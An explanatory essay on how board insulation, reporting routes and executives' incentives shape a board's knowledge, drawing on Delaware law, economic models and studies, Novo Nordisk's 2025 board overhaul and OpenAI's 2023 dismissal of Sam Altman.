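# How board structure and information affect the oversight of AI companies under commercial pressure

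## What a board does and how it learns about its company

A board of directors appoints a company's chief executive, can dismiss that person, and oversees the company without running it day to day. In most companies the shareholders elect the board, so the people with money at stake choose who oversees the company. The founders of some AI companies feared that investors would push for quick launches and growth at the expense of safety, so they gave power over the board to people with no financial stake. The result is an insulated board, meaning that investors can choose or remove few or none of its members.

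Directors on such a board can put safety ahead of profit without losing their seats. But investors also bring a board information, because they and their analysts make a living by finding out how companies are really doing. When the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been candid with it. He was reinstated within five days. If directors in that position know too little, the remedy depends on whether the cause is their insulation or something that would leave any board uninformed.

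### Overseeing and managing

Delaware law governs both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and it gives directors very wide authority. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter makes the board responsible for managing the company or directing the people who do. A part-time board can't run a sizeable company itself, so it directs the executives who do. The board approves strategy and budgets, oversees risk, sets executives' pay, and chooses the chief executive and replaces them if necessary. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists roughly the same duties in its governance standard, the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023).

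The power to replace the chief executive matters most here. Karnofsky's *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, which draws on his service on several nonprofit boards, proposes that a good director will get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would serve the organisation's mission. To meet that standard, a director has to know a fair amount about what the chief executive is doing.

Most directors have other jobs, though. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) reports that a typical board has about ten members and meets about eight times a year. Some directors are executives of the company. The rest come from outside, and those with no tie to the company likely to bias their decisions count as independent. By the usual tests, which the OECD lists, an independent director has no job at the company, no significant business or family link to it or its managers, and no pay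 from it beyond the director's fee. Most countries' laws or codes also call for some directors to be independent of any large shareholder. These tests cover only a director's ties, so someone can pass all of them while knowing almost nothing about the company.

### What directors owe, and how much they must know

Directors owe the company duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for oneself. Care means making informed decisions, but this duty is too mild to close the information gap, the difference between what executives know about the company and what the board knows. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors need to review only the information that is material to a decision. They should read management's information critically, but courts step in only for gross negligence. Section 141 of the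 Delaware Code also fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. So a director who reads what executives send, asks sensible questions and notices no warning sign has probably done what the law requires, even if the executives left out something important.

Courts nonetheless require directors to make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, under a line of cases named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this requirement in 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a suit over a listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. According to a case summary on JD Supra, the directors had no committee on food safety, no regular process for managers to report on it and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell nominally complied with federal monitoring rules, but the court held that this did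 not show any monitoring by the board. The American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* recounts that managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants and that the board's minutes show no discussion of them. These were a shareholder's allegations, which the court took as true to decide whether the suit could go ahead.

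Executives also have a duty to pass bad news up. McDonald's shareholders accused an executive responsible for human resources of ignoring red flags about sexual harassment, which they said he had to deal with or report to the chief executive and the board. He argued that officers had no such legal obligation, but the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in January 2023 that they do. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Concludes That Duty of Oversight Applies to Officers*, the court reasoned that officers run the business every day and are best placed to spot trouble, and that the board relies on them for timely information.

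### Three ways to loosen the shareholders' hold

Ordinarily, the holders of a majority of shares can remove any director, with or without cause. But Section 141 also lets founders use the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, to give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic used such a class of shares to set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as outside counsel, describes a plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

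A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit corporation that controls a for-profit company, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and Karnofsky points out that only the other directors can remove a director. He thinks such a board usually has great power, pays little attention, has no clear responsibilities and answers to almost nobody. The parent's directors are also further removed from the work, because the subsidiary runs the business.

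A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires them to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors satisfy their duty to balance these considerations if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The PBC form leaves open who elects the directors.

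A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A committee of directors had negotiated a financing that would raise two investors' combined stake in the company from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for shareholders. The court held that directors of a PBC cannot pursue that goal alone, and it dismissed the claims against the committee.

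A PBC's board can therefore turn down money for the sake of safety with some legal protection. But PBC status does little to keep the board informed. The one report that the Delaware Code adds for PBCs, due at least every two years, goes to shareholders. Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances profit against other interests, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

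### How facts reach a board

Boards learn about their companies by the routes below. The last column marks what insulation takes away.

| Route | What it brings | Who controls it | Does an insulated board lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' papers and presentations | Plans, results, requests for approval | The chief executive | No |
| Board committees | A closer look at one subject | The board, though executives supply most of the material | No |
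| Internal and external auditors | Checks on controls, risk and accounts | The audit committee, if auditors report to it | No |
| Outside advisers | A second opinion | The board, if it has a budget | No |
| Staff | First-hand knowledge, including of what went wrong | Whoever sets the rules on talking to directors | No |
| Investor directors | Knowledge of finances and rivals, with an investor's staff behind it | The investor | Yes, wholly or mostly |
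| Share price and analysts | Outsiders' running verdict on the business | The market | Only if the company is unlisted |
| Press | What reporters can find out | Nobody in the company | No |

Directors get most of their information from papers that executives prepare. These include any operational reporting, meaning regular information about what the company is building, testing and releasing, and what has gone wrong. The papers are hard to absorb in a hurry. Shapira and colleagues cite a practitioner study in which directors of large companies received around 600 pages before a meeting and spent three to four hours on them, or about three pages a minute. In a related survey, 57 percent of directors had trouble finding the key messages in their papers, and 42 percent said managers were not up-front enough about bad news. The 42 percent figure reflects directors' suspicions, and directors are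 poorly placed to know what they were not told.

A committee that sees only executives' papers has the same weakness as the full board. It helps to have an independent channel, a route by which facts reach the board without passing through the chief executive. The OECD recommends that the internal auditor have direct access to the board, that outside directors be able to speak to the head of risk, and that employees have a confidential contact point at the audit committee or a similar body. Karnofsky suggests a staff liaison, a director whose job is to talk to employees often and in confidence. He adds that employees tend to find directors mysterious or frightening and so share little with them. Much of what a board learns therefore depends on communication norms, the expectations, written or not, about what executives and staff tell the board, when they tell it, and whether staff may go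 to it directly.

A board insulated from investors most clearly loses investor directors. In *Board 3.0*, Gilson and Gordon (2019) take as a model the boards of companies owned by private equity firms, where the firm has money at risk and its people study the business closely. They contrast these with the usual public-company board, which depends on management for information from inside the company and so relies on the share price to judge management's performance. An insulated board at an unlisted company also depends on management, but has no share price to use. The share price is missing because the company is unlisted, however, and a listed company can also have an insulated board.

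It is less clear how much of the lost information concerns safety. An investor director wants to know about revenue, rivals and the next funding round, and will care about a failed safety test mainly when it affects those. Still, a director who asks every month about upcoming launches will learn of them and can ask who tested each product.

### Pressure on decisions and pressure on reports

Commercial pressure is the push to launch, grow or raise money, and it comes from investors, rivals, customers and staff who own shares. It can affect the board's decisions directly, as when directors know that a model did badly in testing but approve its release because a competitor is about to release one. It can also affect what executives report to the board. If they leave the test result out of the board papers, directors may approve the release without knowing about it.

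Insulating a board from commercial pressure helps protect its decisions but does little to improve what executives report to it, since they still have targets to meet and often own shares. It may even make reporting worse, because an executive who wants a launch has a reason to withhold information from a board that is willing to stop it. Economists have built formal models in which chief executives tell a friendly board more than a watchful one.

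### Four explanations for an uninformed board

When a board did not know something important about its company, its insulation from investors may be the reason. The best evidence for this would be a fact that investors knew and the directors didn't, or a gap in the board's knowledge that opened when investor directors left. If the investors learned of the matter from the newspapers too, the explanation is much weaker. Directors can also be poorly informed without being insulated, which is a reason not to assume that insulation is the cause. Gilson and Gordon describe the directors of ordinary public companies, whose shareholders can vote them out, as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated".

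Alternatively, executives may have withheld the information. To show this, one would look for proof that a particular executive knew it, had an occasion to tell the board, and left it out or misstated it. A false answer to a direct question is stronger evidence than silence, and so is a pattern of executives reporting good news promptly and awkward news late or not at all.

A third possibility is that part-time directors lacked the time, staff or expertise to absorb the information available to them. Kastiel and Nili use the term "informational capture" for directors who are independent on paper but rely on management because they cannot obtain or digest information themselves (summarised in Mondaq's *How Independent Are Independent Directors?*). Evidence for this explanation would be that the fact was in the board papers, or available on request, and no director noticed it or asked for it.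 Very short meetings would also be evidence. *Closing the Information Gap* (Davis, 2019) notes that board meetings at the carmaker Nissan averaged 19 minutes under Carlos Ghosn.

Finally, perhaps nobody had set up a reporting system, as the shareholder alleged at Blue Bell. The signs would be that the company had no committee, timetable or rule about what had to go to the board, and that harmless facts went unreported as well as damaging ones.

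More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and some evidence fits several of them. Blue Bell's managers had the listeria results and the board did not discuss them, which is consistent with managers hiding the results but also with no one having told them to pass such results on. Shapira and colleagues argue that overloaded directors make it easier for managers to hide damaging information. The explanations are still worth separating because each calls for a different remedy. Bringing investors back would not help a board that does not read its papers, and a larger staff would not help directors whose chief executive misleads them unless that staff can get information without going through the chief executive.

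### Three questions for every case

The cases that follow involve companies as different as an AI developer, an aircraft maker and a bank, and the same questions apply to each.

The question of who sits on the board includes who chose the directors, who can remove them, and whether any of them understands the technology and has the time to follow it.

A right to request information is less useful to a board than a regular report, because directors have to know something exists before they can ask for it. In Anthropic's original plan, as Morley and colleagues describe it, the trustees had a broad right to request information, but the company could refuse for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential data.

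Every board can respond to what it learns by dismissing the chief executive, but that is a drastic response to a doubt about one product. Directors who have no smaller power, such as the power to delay a release, may end up doing nothing.

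## What studies of other companies find about distance and information

Economists have long studied whether companies do better when outsiders oversee them. Researchers can count a board's outside directors and look up the company's profits, but they can rarely see what executives tell the board. Most of the evidence on the information gap between executives and directors is therefore indirect, and almost none of it concerns safety.

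The research also covers two kinds of distance that are easy to confuse. A director is distant from the chief executive if she has no job, business or friendship to lose by opposing him. A board is distant from investors if they can't replace it. Protecting a board from being replaced by investors doesn't make its directors distant from the chief executive, and many of them may still be his friends.

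### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005), a working paper published in a journal in 2007, models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. He welcomes the advice. Monitoring in the model means overruling his choice of project, which he dislikes partly because he prefers a somewhat different project from the one best for shareholders, and partly because he values being in charge. The board does both jobs better when it is well informed, and it depends on him for information about the company.

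The model has four stages. First, shareholders choose how independent the board will be, meaning how little its members lose by opposing the chief executive. Second, the chief executive learns which set of projects is worth considering. Sometimes the board learns this too, and if it doesn't, the chief executive decides whether to tell it. Third, the board investigates and decides how hard to monitor. Finally, either the board gains control of the decision and makes it, or the chief executive decides after hearing the board's advice.

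If the chief executive withholds information, the board doesn't know which projects to investigate. It can't give useful advice, and if it gains control, it has to guess what to do. It therefore has less reason to intervene than an informed board, and the chief executive knows this. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board is more likely to overrule him.

Adams and Ferreira work out exactly when he will talk. Write *I* for the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* for the value he puts on keeping control. Let *S* be his uncertainty about the best project (measured as a variance) when he gets no useful advice, and *s* the smaller uncertainty that remains when an informed board advises him. Telling the board raises the chance that it takes the decision out of his hands by *I* × *s*. He tells it if

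(*S* − *s*) + *I* × *s* × (*s* − *b*) ≥ 0.

The first bracket is his gain from better advice. The rest is the extra chance that the board overrules him, multiplied by what this does to him: an informed board at least removes the remaining uncertainty, which is worth *s* to him, but he loses *b*. A chief executive who values control at no more than *s* will always talk. For one who values it more, there is a cut-off at

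*I* = (*S* − *s*) / (*s* × (*b* − *s*)).

He tells a board everything if its independence is at or below this level, and nothing if it is above. The more he cares about control, the lower this level is.

Shareholders who understand this should pick a fully independent board if the cut-off is 1 or more, because the chief executive will tell even that board everything. Otherwise, they can pick either a board just friendly enough to be told or a fully independent board that has to manage without the chief executive's information. Adams and Ferreira prove that shareholders should never pick the fully independent but uninformed board if the chief executive is likely enough to be the only one with the information, since a board with no other way to learn about the company gains little from being strict.

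Adams and Ferreira think it is hard for a board to punish a chief executive for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what information they need. If there is often nothing to report, an executive's silence doesn't prove that they are withholding something, and a board that punished it every time would punish many honest executives.

They also look at splitting advising and monitoring between two boards, as German companies do, assuming that the advisers don't pass on what they hear. The chief executive then tells the advisers everything, since they can't overrule him. He tells the monitors only if he values control very little. The monitors can be fully independent without the company losing any advice, but they often know only what they find out for themselves.

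In the model, independence means independence from the chief executive. In the basic version, the directors want exactly what shareholders want. The chief executive would share as little with an investor on the board who was ready to overrule them as with any other such director. The model therefore supports the explanation that executives withhold information from strict boards, whether or not those boards are insulated.

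Insulation might still matter indirectly, through what the directors want. In an extension of the model, Adams and Ferreira show that a board gives more accurate advice when its aims are close to the chief executive's, because it has less reason to slant its advice to steer him. By the same logic, a safety-minded board would give less useful advice to a chief executive in a hurry to launch, and would veto him more often. He might tell more to investors who also want the launch, but only because they are unlikely to stop it.

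This is all theory, and Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be difficult to test how much managers share with their boards. The model also leaves out the risk that a chief executive who hides a problem may get caught, which matters a great deal in practice.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Adams and Ferreira's model. An executive knows of a problem with a product that is ready to launch. The launch is worth 10 to her if she keeps quiet. If she tells the board, its advice raises the value to 12, but the board may veto the launch, leaving her with nothing.

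If the board vetoes a launch with probability *v*, telling it about a problem is worth 12 × (1 − *v*) to her on average. She needs this to be at least 10, so she tells the board only if *v* is 1 in 6 or less. If the board vetoes half of such launches, telling is worth 6 and she keeps quiet. But half may be the right share to stop. In that case, a board that lowers its veto rate to 1 in 6 so that she will talk hears about every problem but lets through some launches it should stop.

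Now suppose the board finds out about a hidden problem with probability *q*. If it does, the executive loses the launch and suffers a further loss of 10, perhaps because she loses her job. Hiding the problem is then worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q*, or 10 − 20*q*. With the board that vetoes half the time, she does better to disclose the problem once *q* exceeds 0.2.

| Chance that a hidden problem comes out | Value of hiding it | Highest veto chance at which telling is at least as good |
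|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 in 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5 in 6 |

A board can therefore be strict and still well informed if executives expect it to learn what they withhold. This is a strong argument for giving the board an independent source of information, for example by letting staff speak to directors in confidence or, in a bank, by having the head of risk report to the board. Such a source is useful even if the board never learns anything from it, because knowing it exists changes what executives choose to tell the board.

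The result depends on the penalty as well as the chance of discovery. If an executive who is discovered loses the launch and only 2 more, hiding is worth 10 − 12*q*, and *q* has to exceed one third before she talks to the board that vetoes half the time. A board that forgives concealment whenever the launch goes well will have trouble getting the truth, even with good sources among the staff. The executive's choice also depends on the chance of discovery she expects, which may be lower than the real one.

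### What friendly directors cost

In Adams and Ferreira's model, a friendly board gives up some monitoring and gets information in return. It is doubtful whether this happens in real companies. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reviews a study by Hwang and Kim of directors at Fortune 100 companies between 1996 and 2005. Hwang and Kim checked whether each director had attended the same university as the chief executive at about the same time, or shared military service, a home region, an academic subject or an industry with them. They classed a director with two or more such ties as socially dependent, even if she passed the usual tests of independence.

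Boards that were independent only by the usual tests did not pay chief executives significantly less, in the statistical sense, than other boards did. Boards with a majority of socially independent directors paid an average of $3.3 million less, in a sample where pay averaged $12.8 million. Chief executives with socially dependent boards were also less likely to lose their jobs.

Hwang and Kim tested whether the extra pay was deserved because these companies were harder to run and their chief executives needed a friendly board's advice. The higher the extra pay that they attributed to social ties, the worse the company's later operating performance, so the results gave no sign that friendly directors were learning more and advising better. The study did not examine what the directors knew, however, and Tung notes that it leaves out some other influences on pay, such as whether the chief executive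 took part in choosing the directors.

### When outside directors help

Simply comparing companies that have many outside directors with companies that have few shows little about the effect of outside directors. A company in trouble may bring in outsiders, who then appear to have caused the trouble. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, in a survey of research on boards, treat this as the field's central difficulty, since the same circumstances affect both who joins a board and what it does.

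Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided much of the problem by using a change in the rules. Between 1999 and 2003, the US stock exchanges and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law passed after the Enron scandal, began to require listed companies to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors and a board with a majority of them. Companies that fell short had to add outsiders whether they were doing well or badly. The researchers compared the change in these companies' performance between 2000 and 2005 with the change at companies that already complied. A 2007 draft of the study covers 2,897 companies, and 36 percent of those in the comparison did not meet the audit-committee rule in 2000.

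They then sorted companies by how hard it was for an outsider to learn about them. They counted a company as hard to learn about if few stock analysts covered it, if the analysts' earnings forecasts disagreed, or if those forecasts turned out to be far off.

On average, adding outsiders made no clear difference, but this average combined two opposite effects. The figures below, which Tung reports from the published study, are for a 10 percent increase in the percentage of independent directors. Tobin's Q is the market value of a company's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them.

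| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies easiest for outsiders to understand | Quarter hardest to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

This is the best available evidence that information determines whether outside directors are useful. It also bears on insulation, because these were listed companies whose shareholders could vote the new directors out. Even without insulation, outside directors did badly at the companies that were hardest to understand.

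An AI developer probably belongs among the companies that are hard to understand. Its most important products may be unreleased models that few outsiders have tested, and if it is unlisted, there are few or no earnings forecasts. This is an extrapolation, because the study included no such companies.

There are other reasons for caution. Tung points out that analysts' difficulties are only a rough guide to directors' difficulties, since directors can ask for documents that analysts never see. Executives also have some control over how well analysts understand the company, through their earnings guidance. And outside directors may make an opaque company easier to understand over time, if they can get it to disclose more. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* looks at companies that had to add independent directors and finds that the difference in knowledge between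 insiders and outsiders changed afterwards.

Not every study finds that the effects cancel out on average. Tosun's *Changes in Corporate Governance* examined listed US companies from 1998 to 2009 and found that return on assets and sales growth fell at those that had to make their boards more independent. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Tosun's period includes the financial crisis and the method is different. Neither result gives much support to the view that independence is enough.

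Duchin and colleagues also checked whether directors' financial expertise, academic posts or executive jobs elsewhere affected performance, and found no significant effect. Tung takes this as a sign that directors do more good by monitoring than by advising. If that's right, it weakens the case for a friendly board, because in Adams and Ferreira's model a chief executive who values control highly shares information only if the board's advice is good enough. The finding is weaker evidence about whether technical expertise would help the board of an AI company, since no director in the study was assessing the safety of a model.

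### What investors learn by visiting

Investors in start-ups don't have analysts' forecasts, so they have to learn about the company in other ways. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, often take board seats and spend time with the founders. The companies they back tend to do well, but this may only be because the firms are good at picking them.

In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend separated the two explanations by studying new airline routes. A route that shortens the trip between an investor and a company it has already backed makes visits easier without changing the investor's choice of company. If the company then does better, the visits are a likely reason. According to MIT News, the sample covered nearly 23,000 start-ups and more than 3,000 venture capital firms over 30 years. The researchers also allowed for regional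 economic trends, since a booming city might attract new flights and produce successful start-ups at the same time.

After a new direct flight route opened, the companies became more innovative and more likely to reach a successful exit, in which investors can sell their stake through a stock-market listing or a takeover. Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed venture capitalists, and almost 90 percent said that direct flights led them to interact more with their companies and helped them understand what the companies were doing.

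Only the survey concerns information, and it records investors' opinions of themselves. Visits may also work in other ways, such as through introductions to customers or pressure to work harder. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that strict overseers always end up uninformed. Venture capitalists are not friendly directors in Adams and Ferreira's sense, because they can refuse further money and often help to remove founders. But they visit companies and see for themselves, so founders can't easily control what they learn. In the worked example, regular visits would raise the chance that a hidden problem comes out.

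A director with no financial stake could visit just as often. But a venture capitalist earns a living from this work and stands to lose money by neglecting it, whereas a part-time director of a nonprofit usually has another job. An insulated board could make up for some of this by paying directors for more of their time or giving them staff, though that would not guarantee the same motivation. However, the investors in this study were trying to build valuable companies, and more patents and better exits don't show that anyone was looking for dangers to the public.

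### Companies owned by foundations

Northern Europe has the longest record of companies that ordinary investors don't control. Many large companies there belong to industrial foundations, which are self-governing nonprofits that own one or more businesses. A foundation has no shareholders, and nobody can take it over.

Foundation-owned companies in Denmark and Germany have performed about as well as others, according to earlier studies listed in lecture slides by Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School. The slides also list why economists would expect foundation ownership to work badly: nobody at the foundation has a personal profit motive, its wealth is tied up in one business, no outsider can buy control, and the managers may end up controlling the foundation that is supposed to oversee them. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, an account of a talk by Thomsen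 at a Thai business school, describes a more recent comparison of 318 listed companies between 2000 and 2020. It found that the foundation-owned companies were more profitable than family-owned or investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry.

So a board that ordinary investors can't replace doesn't necessarily ruin the company. A 2023 review, also titled *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, reaches a similar view from research in Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the US. It warns, though, that the arrangement needs a climate of good governance that "cannot be taken for granted".

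Thomsen finds elsewhere that these companies also borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often than other companies. The figures are consistent with two explanations for the low turnover of managers. Overseers may be patient, and a company that plans decades ahead may be right to keep its managers through a bad year. Or overseers without money at stake may be slow to notice a failing chief executive, or may notice and do nothing.

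Hansmann and Thomsen tried to explain the good results by comparing foundations with one another. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), they studied 113 foundation-owned companies. The Tinbergen Institute's announcement of an earlier version describes the data as Danish and covering 2003 to 2008. They combined several features of each foundation's structure into one measure, managerial distance, which is roughly how separate the foundation is from the management of the company it owns. "Virtual ownership" is the idea that a foundation's directors can judge the company as an owner would, even though they have no money of their own in it.

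Companies with more managerial distance from their foundations performed better, which Thomsen's slides summarize as distance enhancing performance. This is some evidence against the view that overseers mainly need to be close to the business. If closeness gave overseers valuable information and distance left them ignorant, the companies most entangled with their foundations should have performed best.

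A company owned by a foundation can be seen as having two boards. The company's own directors can stay close to the executives and advise them, while the foundation stands further back and judges the results. This resembles the split between advisers and monitors in Adams and Ferreira's model. It may work well for judging profits, because a foundation can read the accounts without much help from the chief executive. Safety is harder to judge from a distance, because there is no audited measure of how close a model came to causing harm.

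The correlation may also mislead, because nobody assigned distance to these foundations at random. A foundation whose company is thriving has little reason to interfere and may let its people become less involved, while a foundation whose company is in trouble may send its own people in. Good performance would then produce distance instead of the other way round. Larger or older companies might also have both more formal structures and better profits. Bernstein and colleagues used new airline routes to rule out this kind of problem, but Hansmann and Thomsen had nothing comparable.

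Foundation-owned companies also differ from insulated AI companies because their owners depend on profit. A foundation gets its income from the company's dividends, so it has a strong interest in profit even though no individual gets rich from it. The trustees who elect directors at Anthropic have no such stake. When a foundation-owned company is listed, its board can also learn from the share price, analysts and minority shareholders. The Danish record shows that companies can do without control by ordinary investors, but many of these companies still get information from them.

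### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, is an example of how a controlling foundation may respond when it thinks a board has missed something. The company became Europe's most valuable in 2024. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that its shares fell by more than 40 percent in 2025 as its American rival Eli Lilly took market share. Novo cut its profit growth forecast three times that year and announced 9,000 layoffs, according to The Sun Malaysia. It also replaced its chief executive.

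On 21 October 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that seven of its twelve directors would leave. All seven were independent, and they included the chair, Helge Lund, and the vice chair. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has a majority of the votes, proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to replace Lund. Sørensen had been Novo's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. Shareholders elected him in November.

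The foundation complained that the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the US market and too cautious about changing the management. Sørensen admitted that such things are easier to see in hindsight, but told reporters that "management, and thereby also the board, was too slow in recognizing these fundamental changes", as quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*. The words "and thereby" suggest that the board relied on its executives' view of the market and so missed the change when they did.

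Lund instead said the departing directors and the foundation disagreed about how much of the board to replace and how fast. The board had proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much wider change. "It has not been possible to reach a common understanding," Lund said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). Sørensen also told reporters that the disagreement was about the urgency and scope of the renewal, according to BioSpace. So both sides agree on what they were arguing about in October. The foundation judged that the board had been slow, but it had an interest in justifying what it did.

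Even if the judgement that the board was too slow is right, it is difficult to blame a lack of information from investors. Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, the company that manages the foundation's wealth, was already a director and stayed on, BioPharma Dive reported. The controlling owner therefore had someone on the board during the months when it was supposedly too slow. Because the company was listed, directors could also watch the share price and read what analysts wrote, and Eli Lilly's progress was publicly known. The foundation criticised the board publicly only after the share price had collapsed, so the timing gives no evidence that it saw the trouble before the market did.

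The board also had members from inside the company, with employee-elected directors holding four of its twelve seats in 2025. Danish law entitles employees to elect up to half as many directors as shareholders do, and Novo Nordisk (2026) says these directors have the same rights and duties as the others. An employee director can be an excellent independent source of news about problems in a factory or laboratory, but one elected by the staff of the Danish parent company may not have known how American patients were buying obesity drugs.

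The remaining explanation is that directors had the facts, or could easily have had them, but were slow to see what they meant. The foundation's later choices fit this. Insider.gr reported that in February 2026 the company nominated two drug-industry veterans: Jan van de Winkel, chief executive of the Danish biotech company Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, who had held senior jobs at Takeda and, before that, Eli Lilly. Both can interpret what the executives tell them about the market. But choosing them doesn't prove that the old board lacked industry knowledge, and a new chair would probably want to bring in his own people anyway.

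A nonprofit owner can also be a source of commercial pressure, as Novo's foundation was. It intervened because the company was losing ground to a rival, and it backed a new chief executive who wanted a tougher "performance culture". It had the votes to replace most of the board within weeks. A nonprofit that controls a company for the sake of safety could use the same power to resist commercial pressure, if it learned of a danger in time. The foundation could see from Novo's falling share price that something was wrong, but a safety problem that customers and investors haven't noticed produces no such signal.

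The overhaul brought the foundation much closer to the company. Sørensen gave up the chair of Novo Holdings (2025) but now chaired both the foundation and the drugmaker, and he planned to hold both roles for two or three years. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned 1.6 percent of Novo, abstained when shareholders first elected him and announced in March 2026 that it would abstain again, citing concerns about shareholder protection, according to Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*. A researcher who measured managerial distance at Novo that spring would have found little of it, alongside a share price that had roughly halved in a year, but the poor performance came before the foundation moved closer to the company.

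## OpenAI, 2019 to 2023: a nonprofit board that was not told

The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board because it wanted its company to earn more. OpenAI's founders gave control of their company to a nonprofit so that its board could put the public first. In November 2023, the board used that control to dismiss Sam Altman. Directors who voted to dismiss him have since testified that they could no longer rely on what he told them. Much of their testimony comes from a May 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival AI company, accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose.

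### Who sat on the board and whom it served

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it needed more money to train its models, so it created a for-profit company that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which is based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion more in 2023. Hao also writes that some colleagues of Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, concluded that the 2019 deal gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them.

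The directors had no duty to make money for Microsoft. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors must be faithful to its mission. Microsoft had no board seat and no vote on who joined the board.

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three of them ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board had not filled the seats of three directors who had left earlier that year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Will Hurd, a former congressman; and Shivon Zilis, who works for Musk's company Neuralink.

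The vacancies made the dismissal possible. Altman's opponents would have needed five votes on a board of nine but needed only four on a board of six, and Sutskever and the independent directors made exactly four. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had to wait until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

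### What the independent directors say they missed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not being informed, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis, then a director, testified that the board voiced "extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she is the mother of four of Musk's children, but McCauley gave the same account.

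It is less clear why nobody told the board. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and the public's response surprised its own staff. An executive who expected a small demonstration might not have thought of telling the board. In 2024 Toner used the episode as an example of Altman withholding information. In a later interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said it showed how fast AI companies make decisions when competition is fierce. The launch alone doesn't show whether OpenAI failed to tell the board out of haste or concealed the launch deliberately.

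"The board" is also imprecise here, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors when ChatGPT came out and, as the company's leaders, almost certainly knew about it beforehand. The information gap was between the directors who worked at OpenAI and those who did not.

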